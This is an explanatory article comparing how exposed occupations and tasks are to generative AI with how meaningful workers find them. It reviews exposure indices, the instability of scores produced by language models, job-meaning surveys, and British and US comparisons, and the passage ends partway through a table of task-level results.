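# Are the Most Meaningful Occupations the Most Exposed to Generative AI?

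## How job meaning and exposure to generative AI are measured

Generative AI refers to systems that produce text, code, images or other content, including agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Since the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have tried to estimate which occupations generative AI could change most. Psychologists and sociologists have been asking workers for much longer how worthwhile they find their jobs. Determining whether the most meaningful occupations are also the most exposed requires both kinds of measurement, and the answer depends a good deal on what each one includes.

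One expectation behind the question is that machines will take over the drudgery and leave people the interesting work. *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries* (Woodruff, Shelby and colleagues, 2024) reports on workshops held in July 2023 with 54 people from seven fields, including advertising, journalism, law and software development. Participants still mostly pictured generative AI as a tool for menial work, with a person checking the result, but they also thought it could worsen the deskilling and dehumanization they already saw in their industries.

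The rival expectation is that generative AI affects the tasks people would want to keep. As Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) point out in *When AI Does the Work*, earlier automation mainly mechanized routine tasks, whereas generative AI takes part in writing, idea generation and other creative production. A worker may then spend the day judging and correcting drafts, and no longer own a piece of work from start to finish. Both this expectation and the first, that AI mostly affects tasks people would gladly lose, could be true of the same job.

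### Tasks and exposure

Most of the research starts from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. For each occupation, O*NET lists the tasks workers perform, the abilities the job requires, and survey answers about working conditions. A task is one activity within a job, such as preparing tax returns for small businesses or involving parent volunteers in a kindergarten's activities. Version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs.

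Exposure is an estimate of how much of a task or occupation AI could do or greatly speed up. It differs from automation, in which AI does the task with little human involvement, and from augmentation, in which AI helps a person who still does the task and is responsible for it. A task or occupation can have a high exposure score whether it is automated, augmented, or done without AI.

The best-known early index predates generative AI. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of the University of Oxford, asked machine-learning researchers to judge whether 70 occupations were automatable. They trained a statistical classifier on those judgements and nine O*NET variables, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. The variables included originality, knowledge of the fine arts, persuasion and caring for others. Frey and Osborne treated all of these as obstacles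 to automation, so their method more or less assumed that creative work was safe. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief from the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), concludes that the experts underestimated what generative AI would do, since newer indices give high scores to writing, analysis and reasoning.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans instead measured exposure through abilities. They chose ten applications of AI, such as language modelling and image generation, and 52 human abilities from O*NET, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that 2,000 US respondents on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, 200 for each application, judged whether the application could be used for each ability. An occupation's score is the average over its abilities, weighted by how important each one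 is to the job and how much of it the job requires. Felten and colleagues then standardized the scores of 774 occupations, so that zero is average and one is a standard deviation above it. They later published separate scores for generative AI that use only language modelling or only image generation.

Measuring a job's exposure by the abilities it requires can give a very different result from scoring its tasks. Nurski and Ruer (2024) compare the two methods for primary school teachers in *Exposure to generative artificial intelligence in the European labour market*. Oral expression, the most important ability for the job, and oral comprehension both have a language-modelling score of 0.91. But when researchers at the ILO had GPT-4 score the job's tasks in 2023, preparing lesson plans got 0.60, instructing children 0.30 and keeping discipline 0.15. The five tasks that Nurski and Ruer show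 average 0.29. The ability index ranks teaching near the top because teachers talk and listen all day and language models handle language well, but it doesn't measure whether a chatbot can hold the attention of a class of seven-year-olds.

### The rubric of Eloundou and colleagues

Most later work builds on the exposure index from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), by a team at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. Human annotators and GPT-4 sorted tasks into classes by whether access to a language model would cut the time a person needs by at least half, with no loss of quality.

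- A task is directly exposed (E1) if a chatbot such as ChatGPT is enough to reach the threshold.
- It is exposed with added software (E2) if the chatbot alone is not enough, but tools built on top of it could be.
- It is unexposed (E0) if AI saves little or no time, or makes the output worse.

An occupation's exposure score is the number of directly exposed tasks, plus the number exposed only with added software multiplied by a weight, all divided by the total number of tasks. Eloundou and colleagues report scores using weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, with 0.5 as the default. If an occupation has ten tasks, of which two are directly exposed, four are exposed only with added software and four are unexposed, the three scores are 2/10 = 0.2, (2 + 2)/10 = 0.4 and (2 + 4)/10 = 0.6. Eloundou and colleagues also give double weight to tasks that O*NET marks as "core" to the occupation. If the two directly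 exposed tasks were core and the other eight supplementary, the scores would be 0.33, 0.50 and 0.67.

The share of tasks counted as exposed depends heavily on the choice of weight. The human raters found about 15% of tasks directly exposed, and 47% when tasks that need added software are counted in full. With the middle weight, roughly 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. The scores rise with the importance of writing and programming in an occupation and fall with the importance of science and critical thinking, an early hint that exposure varies within "creative" or "intellectual" work.

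In 2023 the rubric classified image generation as added software. For visual artists and designers, a task that depended on making images could therefore count as at most half exposed in the default score and as unexposed in the lowest one.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their measure. The annotators knew language models well but came from few occupations, and they mostly rated general work activities without knowing which job these belonged to. For example, gambling cage workers and online merchants share the activity of executing financial transactions, but cage workers do it across a counter and merchants do it at a computer. The 50% threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. A job scores zero even if a tool saves a third of the time on every one of its tasks.

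*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) lowers the threshold to a 25% saving and combines the ratings with what individual British workers report doing, so two people with the same job title can have different scores. This is an advantage when comparing exposure with job meaning, because individuals also report meaning, and it varies a lot among people in the same occupation.

None of these indices predicts what employers will do. Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing AI that replaces labour from AI that makes it more productive. The ILO brief adds that the scores do not account for whether automation would be profitable, how firms would reorganise the work, or whether lower costs would raise demand for the work. An occupation that scores 0.6 might lose most of its workers, or keep them all and produce more.

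### How the scores age

The exposure scores were made in 2023 and describe the models of that year. The labels for direct exposure refer to ChatGPT as it was when the annotators worked, with GPT-3.5 models and not yet GPT-4. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) shows that studies of Danish firms, British wages and American employment have since used these scores unchanged, often without the original caveats.

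In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, updated November 2026), Dominski, Boes and Lee tried to measure how much exposure has changed as AI has advanced. They split O*NET's tasks into about 99,000 subtasks and had three language models rate each one against four stages of AI: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. The score averages the time AI could save, the share of the work it could complete without a person, and the share in which people have no special advantage. Mean exposure across occupations rises from about 12 points out of 100 at the first stage to 27, 36 and 45 at the next three. The share of tasks that score 50 or more rises from 8% with chatbots to 41% with agents.

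The biggest gains are in computer programming, proofreading, database administration and technical writing, followed closely by medical transcription and office support. Dishwashing and roofing gain very little. The advance has reached both skilled writing and rote typing, so it doesn't clearly support either of the two expectations.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rescored every O*NET task with seven open-weight models and a rubric for a 2026 agent that can browse the web and use office software. When the models received only the task and the rubric, the mean task score was 0.47, compared with 0.35 in the 2023 labels. When they also received news and research passages and facts about the workplace, and had to identify the step that takes up most of the task's time, the mean fell to 0.31. In this second setup, the models gave much less credit for speed-ups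 that would need software nobody has built yet.

Scores for individual occupations changed a lot between the 2023 labels and the version that Mouchel and colleagues also fitted to records of what people use Claude for. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. General pediatricians dropped from 0.48 to 0.05, and court reporters, who had one of the higher 2023 scores at 0.96, now score only 0.21. These changes partly reflect better AI and partly a different way of asking. Fitting to Claude usage also skews the scores towards the occupations Claude's users hold.

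The weight given to software-dependent tasks, introduced in the worked example, changes how many US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. If these tasks count for nothing, the number is 5.5 million under the 2023 labels and 8.6 million under the new fitted labels. At half weight the figures are 36.2 and 30.1 million, and at full weight 74.1 and 45.0 million. Whether measured exposure has risen or fallen since 2023 therefore depends on how much credit one gives to software that does not exist, and Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle how much to give.

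Exposure scores also depend on which model does the rating. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the 2023 rubric and identical tasks to three newer models and got mean exposures that differ by a factor of 3.6. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the same research, the average job has from 14% to 51% of its tasks exposed depending on the model, and accountants rank high with Claude 4.5 but much lower with Gemini 2.5. A single model's labels can also change with its settings. In an earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed only the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and more than 20% of the labels changed. When the prompt included retrieved evidence, less than 1.6% of the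 labels changed.

This is hard to reconcile with Dominski and colleagues' finding that their three models ranked tasks very similarly, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91. The difference may be partly due to what the models were asked. Dominski and colleagues averaged many small judgements about subtasks, and such an average is probably more stable than a coarse label with a 50% cut-off. Their models still differed on the level of exposure, so it seems reasonable to trust the order of occupations more than any particular percentage, and an average of several raters more than a single rater.

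### Which occupations come out on top

The ranking of occupations by exposure is not settled either. The ILO brief compares several exposure indices with wages, as the table shows. A negative correlation means that lower-paid occupations are more exposed.

| Index | What the raters judge | Correlation with wages | Where exposure is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whole occupations | −0.56 | Office support, installation and repair |
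| Felten and colleagues | Abilities | 0.54 | Business, finance and other professional work |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks | 0.42 | Business, finance and other professional work |
| ILO, 2023 version | Tasks | 0.28 | Clerical work |

The ILO revised its index in 2025 using worker surveys, expert reviews and AI ratings, and clerical and administrative jobs are still among the most exposed. UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) lists data entry, document formatting and scheduling as typical of the tasks AI can already do in these jobs. The indices built by Felten's and Eloundou's teams show more exposure in higher-paid professional and analytical work. Whether AI appears more likely to take over drudgery or to affect valued professional work therefore depends partly on the index used.

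Across the whole economy, exposure indices appear to largely agree, though much of that agreement may come from the easy distinction between desk work and physical work. Nurski and Ruer report a correlation of 0.78 between Felten's general index and the ILO's 2023 scores. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) presents a newer index that correlates at about 0.91 to 0.92 with the middle version of Eloundou's, but excluding tasks that need a body lowers the correlation to between 0.38 and 0.43. Rai similarly argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that Felten's and Eloundou's scores largely relabel how cognitive a job is.

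The exposure indices agree least about desk jobs, which is a serious problem here because the interesting comparisons are among those jobs, such as a novelist with a data-entry clerk or a research scientist with a payroll officer. Hardly anyone doubts that novelists are more exposed than roofers. A correlation between meaning and exposure across all occupations could reflect how people feel about office work and manual work more than anything about AI.

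Lund and colleagues note that task lists also leave out tacit knowledge, relationships, trust and the flow of work between listed tasks. These are plausible sources of meaning too, so an index based on task lists can miss the part of a job that its holder values most.

### Measuring meaning

Work meaning is a worker's judgement that the job as a whole is worthwhile, significant or purposeful. Task meaning is the same judgement about a single activity. Nikolova and colleagues stress the difference. A doctor, for example, may find medicine deeply meaningful and the insurance forms pointless. If AI can do the forms, the occupation is both meaningful and partly exposed, even though AI can't do the part the doctor finds meaningful.

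The simplest way to measure job meaning is with a single survey question. The International Social Survey Programme, which runs the same questionnaire in dozens of countries, asks people how far they agree that their job is useful to society. It asks separately whether the job is interesting, lets them help other people and lets them work independently. Some researchers ask about the reverse, perceived pointlessness, which they occasionally call "bullshitness" after the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of bullshit jobs. Single questions are cheap to ask, and large samples let researchers average the answers for many occupations. Their weakness is that respondents decide for themselves what "meaningful" means, so a mathematician may answer yes because the problems are beautiful and a paramedic because the work saves lives.

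Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham, two American psychologists, tried in the 1970s to measure the features of a job that make it motivating. They settled on five, which workers rate on scales from 1 to 7:

- Skill variety is how many different skills the job uses.
- Task identity is whether the worker completes a whole piece of work with a visible result.
- Task significance is how much the work affects other people.
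- Autonomy is freedom to decide how the work is done.
- Feedback is how clearly the work itself lets people know how well they are doing.

The formula for what they called the motivating potential score is

motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback.

The highest possible score is 7 × 7 × 7, or 343. Because the formula multiplies by autonomy and feedback, a very low value for either makes the whole score low, whereas a low value for one of the three features inside the bracket can be offset by higher values for the others. In Hackman and Oldham's theory, only those three features make work feel meaningful. Autonomy produces a sense of responsibility, and feedback gives knowledge of results. A measure of meaning that uses the whole score therefore also depends heavily on autonomy.

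Averaging skill variety, task identity and task significance can hide large differences in task significance. In a hypothetical example, an illustrator might rate the three at 6, 7 and 2, and a hospital nurse at 5, 3 and 7, so both average 5. If both rate feedback at 5, but the illustrator rates autonomy at 6 and the nurse rates it at 4, multiplying the average by autonomy and feedback gives the illustrator 150 and the nurse 100. Yet the nurse would very likely score higher if both were asked whether their jobs are useful to society.

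AI would also affect some parts of the formula more than others. An illustrator who now touches up generated images has probably lost some task identity and skill variety, though the pictures may have the same effect on other people as before. A survey that measures only usefulness to others would miss this loss.

A third approach comes from self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. The theory holds that people have basic needs for autonomy (acting by their own choice), competence (being effective at something that takes skill) and relatedness (connection with other people). Nikolova and colleagues define work meaning as the extent to which a job satisfies these three needs. The theory also underlies much research on intrinsic motivation, the wish to do work for its own sake and not only for pay or status.

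### The creative side and the social side

All these instruments cover two sources of meaning. One is creative and autonomous, and includes originality, skill, and control over a piece of work. The other is social, and includes helping people, belonging, and being useful. O*NET measures the two separately. Its "work values" for each occupation include Independence, which covers creativity, responsibility and autonomy, and Relationships, which covers co-workers, moral values and service to others. Writers, designers and scientists would tend to score well on the first, and nurses, social workers and clergy on the second. Teachers could plausibly score well on both.

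An overall meaning score combines creativity and helping others in proportions that depend on the survey's questions, so two competent surveys can give different lists of the most meaningful occupations. These proportions greatly affect how meaning relates to AI exposure, because much creative work produces text, designs or programs, as generative AI does, while much helping work requires someone to be there in person.

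Some of this contrast comes from how exposure is scored. The index of Dominski and colleagues gives a subtask a lower exposure score if it needs physical presence or interpersonal trust, on the assumption that people keep the advantage there. Care occupations will thus tend to look less exposed partly because the scoring rule counts human contact as a barrier, much as Frey and Osborne's 2013 scoring counted originality as one. A negative correlation between helping and exposure in such an index reflects this assumption in part, so it needs checking against what workers actually do with AI.

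## Comparing occupations: job-meaning surveys set against exposure scores

The most direct comparison of occupations' meaning with their exposure to AI is a small part of *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that AI is more dangerous in an economy that pursues endless growth. One of the researchers' worries is that AI will take over work that gives people a sense of purpose. To see whether it could, they compared one set of job ratings with two sets of exposure scores, published in 2013 and 2023.

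### The comparison of 417 occupations

The job ratings come from PayScale, a company that collects salary data from workers. Between June 2013 and June 2015, 2.7 million people in 505 occupations completed its survey. O'Neill and colleagues scored each occupation by averaging the share of workers who were extremely or fairly satisfied with their job and the share who answered "very much so" or "yes" when asked whether their work makes the world a better place. An occupation in which 80% are satisfied and 50% think they make the world better scores 0.65.

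They used Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation for 2013 and, for 2023, the version of Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings that counts software-dependent tasks in full. Matching the three datasets by occupation code gave 417 occupations. They fitted a straight line to each comparison, with no other variables in the regression.

| Exposure scores | Slope (standard error) | Intercept | Adjusted R² |
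|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | −0.166 (0.013) | 0.699 | 0.269 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | +0.046 (0.020) | 0.597 | 0.010 |

With the 2013 scores, the predicted rating falls from 0.70 for an occupation that computers had no chance of taking over to 0.53 for one they were certain to take over. With the 2023 scores, it rises from 0.60 for an occupation with no exposed tasks to 0.64 for one with every task exposed. The 2013 scores account for about 27% of the variation in the ratings (a correlation of roughly −0.52), and the 2023 scores account for about 1% (roughly +0.11). The slope for the 2023 scores is only just distinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.09.

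In their main text, O'Neill and colleagues describe this result as the negative relation weakening or even reversing. In their supplement, they write that language models can now automate jobs with high satisfaction and meaning just as well as jobs with low. The supplement's description fits the numbers better. If both measures are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.11 implies that about 30% of the occupations in the top quarter for meaning are also in the top quarter for exposure, compared with 25% if there were no relation.

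The analysis supports the claim that satisfying and meaningful occupations were safer than others by the 2013 estimates, but no longer are by the 2023 estimates. That change matters to anyone choosing a career, but it doesn't show that the most meaningful occupations are the most exposed.

### Why the negative relation disappeared

O'Neill and colleagues cite two earlier studies for the negative relation. Jacobs, Verhofstadt and Van Ootegem (2023), in *Unravelling the Link between Automatability and Job Satisfaction*, used the European Working Conditions Survey and found lower job satisfaction in more automatable occupations. They attributed this to the content of the work rather than to differences between the workers or their surroundings. The most important factor was how much originality the work requires, since original work is both harder to automate and more satisfying. They also found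 some evidence that the pattern is stronger among less educated workers. Liu (2023), in *Job quality and automation*, examined whether more automatable occupations in the UK have lower job satisfaction and worse health.

Other studies find a similar pattern, though the effects are modest. Gorny and Woodard (2020), in *Don't Fear the Robots*, combined several surveys with several automation scores and found that job satisfaction is 0.73% to 1.85% lower for each standard deviation increase in automatability. They attribute this mainly to monotony and a low sense of meaning rather than fear of losing the job. In Britain, *Automation risk and subjective wellbeing in the UK* (2024) reports lower job satisfaction among employees in highly automatable jobs, but no general difference in life satisfaction. The British association is stronger among people with higher degrees, which is hard to reconcile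 with Jacobs and colleagues' findings on education.

The finding about originality raises a problem for any before-and-after comparison. Frey and Osborne assumed that originality was an obstacle to automation, which was reasonable for the computers of 2013. Their model therefore gives a low score, almost by construction, to any occupation that requires a lot of originality. If people also enjoy original work more, the scores will correlate negatively with satisfaction whatever computers can do. When O'Neill and colleagues switched to scores not based on this assumption, they changed the method of measurement as well as the date.

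They also changed what was measured, from the chance that computers could do a whole job to the share of its tasks that AI could speed up. O'Neill and colleagues warn that AI "now threatens to automate tasks" in the work of teachers, therapists and senior executives, but a therapist could get a substantial score just because AI could speed up writing letters and case notes.

*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* finds a rank correlation of −0.62 between Frey and Osborne's scores and its own Generative AI Susceptibility Index (GAISI), so UK jobs that looked safe in 2013 tend to look exposed now. If the 2023 scores had exactly reversed the old ranking, their correlation with the PayScale ratings would have been about +0.52, but it was +0.11. Exposure has spread to the meaningful jobs, but it has also stayed high in many of the less meaningful ones.

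A fairer test would keep the method fixed and change only the AI. Dominski and colleagues rate the same subtasks against four stages of AI, so their scores could be used for this. But their rubric gives lower exposure scores to work that depends on interpersonal trust, so nursing and counselling would probably look safe at every stage.

### What the PayScale ratings measure

PayScale's respondents chose to take part. Refinery29 (2015) describes the company's data as the world's largest crowdsourced salary database, so respondents presumably have some interest in comparing their pay, and some may be looking for another job. The sample of 2.7 million averages more than 5,000 people per occupation, which makes random error small but doesn't reduce this selection bias. Nobody seems to have checked whether the bias differs between occupations. It would distort the comparison with exposure only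 if it did, for instance if unhappy web developers were more likely than unhappy roofers to use salary sites.

The meaning question covers only benefit to the world, which is the social side of meaning, and leaves out whether the work is interesting, takes skill or allows freedom. Refinery29 lists clergy at the top with 98%, followed by teachers of English language and literature and surgeons, both with 96%. Gaming supervisors, at 20%, and parking lot attendants, at 5%, are at the bottom.

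Some creative and digital jobs score poorly on this question. According to Fox Business' *Does Your Job Make the World a Worse Place?*, 6.7% of associate directors of creative services and 6.3% of online marketing data analysts thought their job had a negative effect on the world. Only fast food workers had a higher share, at 10.1%. Lead web developers were also among the 30 least meaningful jobs. People in jobs like these write, design and program, and may well enjoy it. A survey that asked about creativity or craft could rank these jobs far higher, and the correlation with exposure would then probably be above 0.11.

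Averaging meaning with job satisfaction reduces this problem a little, since web developers who like their work can say so in the satisfaction question. But it also gives an occupation with 90% meaning and 50% satisfaction (perhaps exhausting care work) the same score as one with 50% meaning and 90% satisfaction (perhaps well-paid programming). O'Neill and colleagues report no separate regressions for the two questions, so the slight positive slope could come from either.

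The ratings are also older than generative AI. They describe work as people experienced it between 2013 and 2015, and O'Neill and colleagues use them with both sets of exposure scores. One advantage is that AI can't have affected the answers. But the comparison misses any change in meaning since then, such as a translator's work becoming less satisfying because it now consists of correcting machine drafts.

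### Pay and education

Education could produce a positive correlation between meaning and exposure even if neither affects the other. In the PayScale data, nearly all the jobs with high reported meaning require at least a bachelor's degree, and most of those with low meaning require a high school diploma or less (24/7 Wall St., 2016). Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, also find higher exposure in well-paid jobs that require more education. In Britain, graduates' average GAISI score is about 10 percentage points, or nearly one standard deviation, above that of people whose highest qualifications are GCSEs (exams taken at about 16) or their equivalent.

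A made-up example shows how much difference education can make. Suppose that among jobs requiring a degree, social workers score 80% for meaning and 0.4 for exposure, while market analysts score 60% and 0.8. Among jobs that don't require one, care assistants score 60% and 0.1, and warehouse clerks 40% and 0.2. In each pair, the more meaningful job is less exposed. Yet across all four jobs the correlation is positive, at about 0.26, because the degree jobs are higher on both measures on average. The correlation in the PayScale data is smaller, so a negative relation among jobs with similar education is quite possible.

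Whether to adjust for education depends on the question. The raw correlation is enough to show whether meaningful occupations are exposed, even though education helps explain it. The adjustment matters for the stronger claim that something about meaningful work itself, such as its creativity, makes generative AI good at it, which a single-variable regression can't support.

Pay is a less convincing explanation. It rises with exposure in most of the newer indices, though Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns call the correlation with income small. Its link to meaning is less clear. In the PayScale survey, people who answered "yes" to the question about making the world better had the highest median pay, $50,600. But PayScale's *The Most and Least Meaningful Jobs* notes that relatively few jobs combine very high pay with very high meaning, and that most of those are in medicine.

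### British occupations and industries

The Skills and Employment Survey 2024 avoids some of PayScale's weaknesses. It covers 5,465 people in paid work in the UK, about half of them reached through a random sample of addresses. Some selection remains, since only 32% of the people chosen for a face-to-face interview gave one, but the researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences in response. In *What Makes Work Meaningful?*, Zhou, Davies and colleagues report on three of the survey's questions: how often the job gives a feeling of a job well done, a feeling of doing useful work, and a sense of belonging. Respondents answered from "never" (1) to "always" (5), and the meaningful work index is the average of the three answers.

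This index is broader than PayScale's question because it covers achievement and company as well as usefulness. It is barely related to pay, with a correlation of 0.03. Among the best-paid third of workers, 28% always feel they do useful work, compared with 34% of the worst-paid third. The index correlates more strongly with freedom to decide how to do one's tasks (0.3), the chance to use one's skills (0.4) and support from managers (0.5).

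The table compares Zhou and colleagues' ranking of occupational groups with exposure scores. The GAISI researchers publish average scores for four skill levels, not for these groups, so the right-hand column gives the average for each group's skill level or levels.

| Occupational group | Meaningful work index | Average GAISI score at its skill level |
|---|---|---|
| Caring and leisure | Highest (4.1) | 0.34 |
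| Skilled trades | Second highest | 0.24 and 0.34 |
| Professional | Middle | 0.47 |
| Managerial | Middle | 0.46 and 0.47 |
| Administrative | Middle | 0.46 |
| Machine operatives | Low | 0.24 |
| Elementary, such as packing | Low | 0.24 |
| Sales and customer service | Low (3.6) | 0.24 and 0.34 |

The most exposed groups rank in the middle for meaning, and the less exposed groups rank at the top and bottom. AI can do little of the work of looking after people and fixing things, which workers find very meaningful, or of packing boxes and minding machines, which they don't. A straight line fitted to this pattern would probably have little slope, much as in the PayScale comparison. Eight broad groups can't settle whether more meaningful work is more exposed, and the middle groups combine very different jobs, since "professional" covers doctors, teachers, lawyers and programmers.

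The pattern by industry is also mixed. Zhou and colleagues find that job meaning is highest in health and social work, education, and construction, and lowest in accommodation and food, transport and storage, finance and insurance, and wholesale and retail.

Construction and health, two of the most meaningful industries, count against the thesis. Elementary occupations in construction have an average GAISI score of 0.12, the second lowest of all the detailed occupations in the survey. Health is more mixed because a hospital also employs receptionists and coders, but *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* finds that jobs in healthcare practice offer the best combination of high pay and low exposure. Finance also contradicts the thesis, because its workers report little meaning and most of the newer indices put financial work among the most exposed.

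Accommodation and transport fit the thesis in the sense that both meaning and exposure are low, but people who worry about AI taking over meaningful work are not usually thinking of cleaning rooms or driving lorries. Among the large industries, education supports the thesis best, but only on the ability-based indices. Teaching's exposure is much lower on task ratings.

The highest GAISI scores belong to information technology professionals (0.518), research and development managers (0.517) and conservation and environment professionals (0.515). People in the last two groups seem likely to care about their work, and a survey of them alone might well support the thesis. But Zhou and colleagues report meaning only for broad groups that combine scientists with other professionals and managers. The top scores are also only slightly above the average for all highly skilled jobs, which is 0.474.

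A better British test would need no new data, because GAISI uses the same survey that asked about meaning. The same six researchers wrote both publications, and they have, or could easily produce, an exposure score and a meaning score for each of several thousand workers. They could then compare workers within occupations as well as between them, and adjust for education and pay. No published study appears to have done this.

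People who use their skills and make their own decisions at work report more meaning, and they tend to hold skilled jobs that GAISI rates as exposed. Care workers report the most meaning, but their jobs are only moderately exposed. These patterns have opposite effects on the correlation between meaning and exposure, so a weak positive or negative correlation would not be surprising.

### Exposure and autonomy

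Autonomy alone has been compared directly with exposure. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Yu (2026) tested the popular idea that automation relieves people of unpleasant work, using 21 O*NET ratings of working conditions in 754 US occupations. Two of the ratings concern discretion, or how free workers are to make decisions and to set their own tasks and priorities. Others cover repetition, hazards, dirt and bad weather. Yu compared the ratings with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, this time the version rated by GPT-4 with half weight for software-dependent tasks, and separately with Felten and colleagues' ability-based index.

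More exposed occupations tend to give workers more freedom. An occupation one standard deviation higher on Eloundou's scores is about 0.33 standard deviations lower on restricted discretion than others in the same broad family, such as healthcare or construction. The difference is 0.46 when larger occupations are given more weight. For repetition and machine pacing, the figures are 0.10 and 0.12, with confidence intervals that include zero. Yu did not test whether the two results differ from each other, but an index that merges them under the label "dull" hides the gap between these estimates.

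This is more favourable to the thesis than anything in the PayScale comparison. If autonomy is what makes work meaningful, the more meaningful occupations appear to be more exposed. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) reports a similar split for individual tasks, with workers stressing creativity and agency in exposed tasks and social connection in less exposed ones.

Some of the relation with autonomy may again reflect the difference between desk jobs and physical jobs. Yu combined all 21 ratings into one score of bad working conditions and found it 0.34 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of exposure. The difference fell to 0.09 when Yu adjusted for how much climbing, kneeling, bending and standing an occupation involves. Adding wages and the required education and experience barely changed it, but the confidence interval then included zero. With Felten's index,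 a difference of 0.19 remained, and its interval excluded zero. Yu reports these adjustments only for the combined score, so it is unclear how much of the relation with discretion would remain after them.

The combined score is also evidence against the expectation that AI will take over drudgery first. Yu counts 286 occupations with worse-than-average conditions and low exposure on both indices, among them construction labourers, lorry drivers, nursing assistants, restaurant cooks and housekeeping cleaners. They account for 41 million jobs, or 32% of employment in the sample. Some of these people may still find their work meaningful. Nursing assistants, for example, have little discretion in many workplaces but an obvious reason to feel useful, so autonomy alone can't measure how meaningful a job is.

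Two other comparisons would help, but neither seems to exist. The first would set exposure scores against O*NET's work values for independence and relationships, to see whether the creative and social sides of meaning correlate with exposure in opposite directions. The O*NET data are public and use the same occupation codes as the exposure scores.

The other study would use surveys that ask people whether their job is socially useless, but few people say that it is. In the British survey, only about 5% of the 5,465 respondents, or roughly 270 people, rarely or never feel they do useful work. That is about one person per occupation if they are spread over a few hundred occupations, so researchers would have to pool data from many countries or years to tell whether the jobs that people find pointless are more exposed than the rest.

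## Comparing tasks: which parts of a job workers value, and which AI can do

Meaning and exposure can be positively related across occupations but negatively related across the tasks within them, or the reverse. An invented example compares a designer's job with a stock clerk's, with exposure scored from 0 to 1 and task meaning from 1 to 5.

| Job | Task | Exposure | Task meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
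| Designer | Concept work | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Designer | Resizing files | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Stock clerk | Training new staff | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Stock clerk | Logging deliveries | 0.4 | 2.0 |

If both people split their time evenly between their two tasks, the designer's job averages 0.6 for exposure and 4.0 for meaning, and the clerk's averages 0.3 and 2.5. The designer's job is therefore both more exposed and more meaningful. But within each job, the more exposed task (file resizing for the designer, delivery logs for the clerk) is one point less meaningful than the other.

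Even when the tasks are pooled, the gap between the jobs keeps the overall correlation positive (+0.38). Differences in education can have the same effect when occupations are compared. So even if O'Neill and colleagues had found a strong positive correlation across occupations, AI could still have been best at the parts of each job that people like least. To test this, researchers need workers to rate their tasks one at a time.

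### How exposed tasks differ from others

Jaspreet Ranjit and three colleagues collected ratings of this kind for *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*. They recruited 202 US workers through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and asked them about tasks from O*NET. They kept only the 171 tasks, from 22 occupations, that at least three participants knew very well.

The workers used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with 33 statements about each task. Five statements are about whether the task seems pointless, such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change." Others are about freedom, happiness and purpose, or whether the worker would lose status by giving up the task. Some are about qualities that AI supposedly lacks, including empathy and creativity.

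Because 171 tasks can't represent the whole economy, Ranjit and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, fill in the same questionnaire for 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations. They prompted the model to answer as a worker in the occupation and to give a short reason before each rating. The main results therefore come from simulated workers, and the real workers' ratings serve as a check.

Ranjit and colleagues measured exposure with the AI Impact Index, which Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) built in *The potential impact of AI innovations on US occupations*. The index compares O*NET's task descriptions with 24,758 AI patents filed in the US between 2015 and 2022. A language model converts each task description, and each patent's title and abstract, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A task's score is the similarity between its list and that of the closest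 patent. For example, a nuclear medicine technologist's task of processing heart function studies on a computer closely matches a patent called "Electrocardiogram analysis". Ranjit and colleagues counted a task as exposed if its score was above the 75th percentile.

They then compared 3,179 exposed tasks with 2,349 less exposed ones, after limiting both groups to computer-based work. For each of the 33 statements they fitted a regression of this form:

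rating = baseline + β × exposed + sector effect + occupation effect + error

"Exposed" is 1 for exposed tasks and 0 for the rest, so β is the difference between the two groups. Because each occupation has its own effect, the estimate gives more weight to comparisons between tasks in the same occupation, but differences between occupations can still affect it. Ranjit and colleagues treated a difference as significant if it survived a correction for testing 33 statements and was at least 0.1 points on the five-point scale, and seven statements met both criteria.

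| The task… | Exposed minus less exposed, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| requires new ideas or creativity | +0.29 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| makes the worker feel happy and positive | +0.13 | 0.09 to 0.17 |
| leaves the worker free to decide how to do it | +0.11 | 0.08 to 0.15 |
| benefits from meeting in person | −0.23 | −0.31 to −0.16 |
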